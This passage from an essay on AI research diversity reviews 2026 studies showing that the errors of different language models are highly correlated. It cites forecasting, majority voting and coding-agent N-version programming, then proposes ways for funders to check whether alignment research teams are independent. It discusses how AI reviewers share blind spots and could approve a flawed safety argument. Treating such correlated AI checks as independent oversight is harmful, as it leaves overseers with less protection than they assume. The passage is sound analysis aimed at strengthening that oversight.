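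Models' errors are also highly correlated in numerical estimates, where there is no list of tempting options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula, the three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The same paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which makes three people's forecasts worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the correlation.

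*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 estimates equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. For repeated answers from one model, the correlation was 0.91, which makes 30 answers equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Using different models therefore helped, but much less than the number of models would suggest.

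Models from different developers don't reliably make different mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families. The study of rough estimates found no clear difference between the two. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that an auditor from another family would make different mistakes from the main judge, and found that it didn't. The most useful second opinion came from pairing a model that was reluctant to commit with a decisive one. This experiment was small, with only two judges, but it suggests choosing a second model by how it behaves.

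Correlated errors also limit voting. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that a model had given. A research field can likewise reject a small team's correct idea if most reviewers share the majority's mistake.

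Correlations between pairs can also make a large group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2 per cent). A statistical model that matched how often pairs failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.6 per cent. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. But diversifying is meant to protect against the rare problem that defeats everyone, and an average over pairs can easily hide such a problem.

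### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents. Using 23 models, coding tools from five companies or projects, and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests. When run on a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

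Most of the failures came from two similar conditions, which required the programs to work out whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three languages. Changing the coding tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65 per cent failed on exactly the same inputs when both came from the same tool, compared with 55 per cent when they came from different tools.

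Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other programs in a group could easily outvote it. Voting did very little about shared faults. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, almost as many as the typical faulty program, because two of their three members usually had the same fault.

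### When a few models do the research

Human research teams bring their own habits and knowledge to a problem. But if the same few AI models choose the experiments, write the code and check the results for every team, all the teams can end up making the models' mistakes, even when they have different agendas and have never met. Ten teams whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent teams. If relying on similar models raised the correlation to 0.77, the level among the forecasting models, the ten teams would be equivalent to 1.3. Nobody knows whether errors in research would be as highly correlated as errors in forecasts, but the loss of independence could be large without any team noticing a change in its own work.

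AI reviewers may not catch the problem. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, it gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. An AI reviewer could approve a flawed safety argument for the same reason, and several AI reviewers might all do so.

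Singer and Garzino Demo think the remedy is to design teams whose AI systems differ from one another. They argue that such teams would search more widely and be slower to settle on a misleading early result. Some members could also pursue unlikely ideas while others checked evidence cautiously, whereas a single researcher would find it hard to do both well. In the most ambitious version, separate groups of AI agents would publish to a shared database, try to replicate each other's findings without seeing how the others had reached them, and compete for resources from artificial funding agencies.

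The paper describes three ways to make the agents differ. The simplest is to sample more randomly from one model, so that its copies give different answers. Another is to give copies different roles, such as economist and political theorist. The deepest differences come from using models with different training data or architectures. The paper excludes "mixture of experts", a common design in which parts of one model handle different inputs, because the parts learn together and share blind spots. It also warns that a model criticising its own work is likely to miss whatever its training left out.

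That warning also counts against using roles, since the economist and the political theorist would have been trained on the same data. The measurements give some support to their ranking. In the study of rough estimates, repeated answers from one model added almost nothing, and answers from different models added only somewhat more. But most of these measurements compare models trained on similar text with similar methods. Singer and Garzino Demo also include systems that work on other principles, such as combining neural networks with symbolic logic, and these might fail in quite different cases. The gain could disappear if such systems are also much less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market, employers who used the newest models made the best hires, even though the errors of these models were more similar than those of models picked at random.

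### Telling real diversity from nominal

A funder can begin by asking each team what would have to be true for its agenda to work, and look for answers that appear on several lists. This takes little enough work to do before awarding a grant, and it would expose the shared assumption in the example of the five agendas. But people rarely list an assumption they have never thought to question. Having each team write the list for a rival agenda would help, unless the whole field takes the same thing for granted. Comparing lists would also miss agendas that would fail together for different reasons, as some of the programs did.

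Another approach is to trace the AI models, datasets, reviewers and recruitment channels that the teams share. Refine's recruitment channels made its participants more alike than their nationalities suggested. The funder could then have one team repeat its main experiment with a different model or dataset. If the conclusion changes, some of the apparent agreement between teams came from their tools. Otherwise, the conclusion may be right, or both models may make the same mistake. Tracing common sources also can't find errors that have no common source. Some of the students who made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment lived 3,000 miles apart and had never met, but they had worked on the same hard problem.

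The most direct test is to give whole teams the planted-flaw experiment suggested in the discussion of the Hong–Page model. Suppose two teams each miss 20 flaws out of 100. If their failures were independent, we would expect them to miss about four of the same flaws (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). If they miss 15 of the same flaws, the second team adds little protection. The testers could then check whether other teams missed those 15 too. If so, the flaws are probably hard to find, and if not, these two teams are unusually alike. A funder can replace one of two similar teams, but a flaw that every team misses calls for a new method. Whatever the cause, the second team provides the same limited insurance, because 15 flaws still get past both.

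Such a test is biased towards familiar flaws, and it also works only if there are enough failures to compare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence for systems that must almost never fail. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that even a single system must pass about 4,600 tests without a failure before we can be 99 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000. Showing that two such systems rarely fail together would take far more tests. Alignment researchers can therefore measure how much their methods overlap on common, fairly mild failures, but for rare and catastrophic ones they have to argue from the methods' assumptions.

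Funders could also ask teams to predict the results of an experiment before anyone runs it. Teams that really have different accounts of how models work should sometimes make different predictions, and the result will then count against at least one of them. If their predictions always match, the teams may mostly be describing the same account in different words. They may also differ on something the experiment didn't test, so the teams should help choose experiments on which they expect to disagree. Even then, two teams can make opposite predictions while both relying on an assumption that the experiment can't test.
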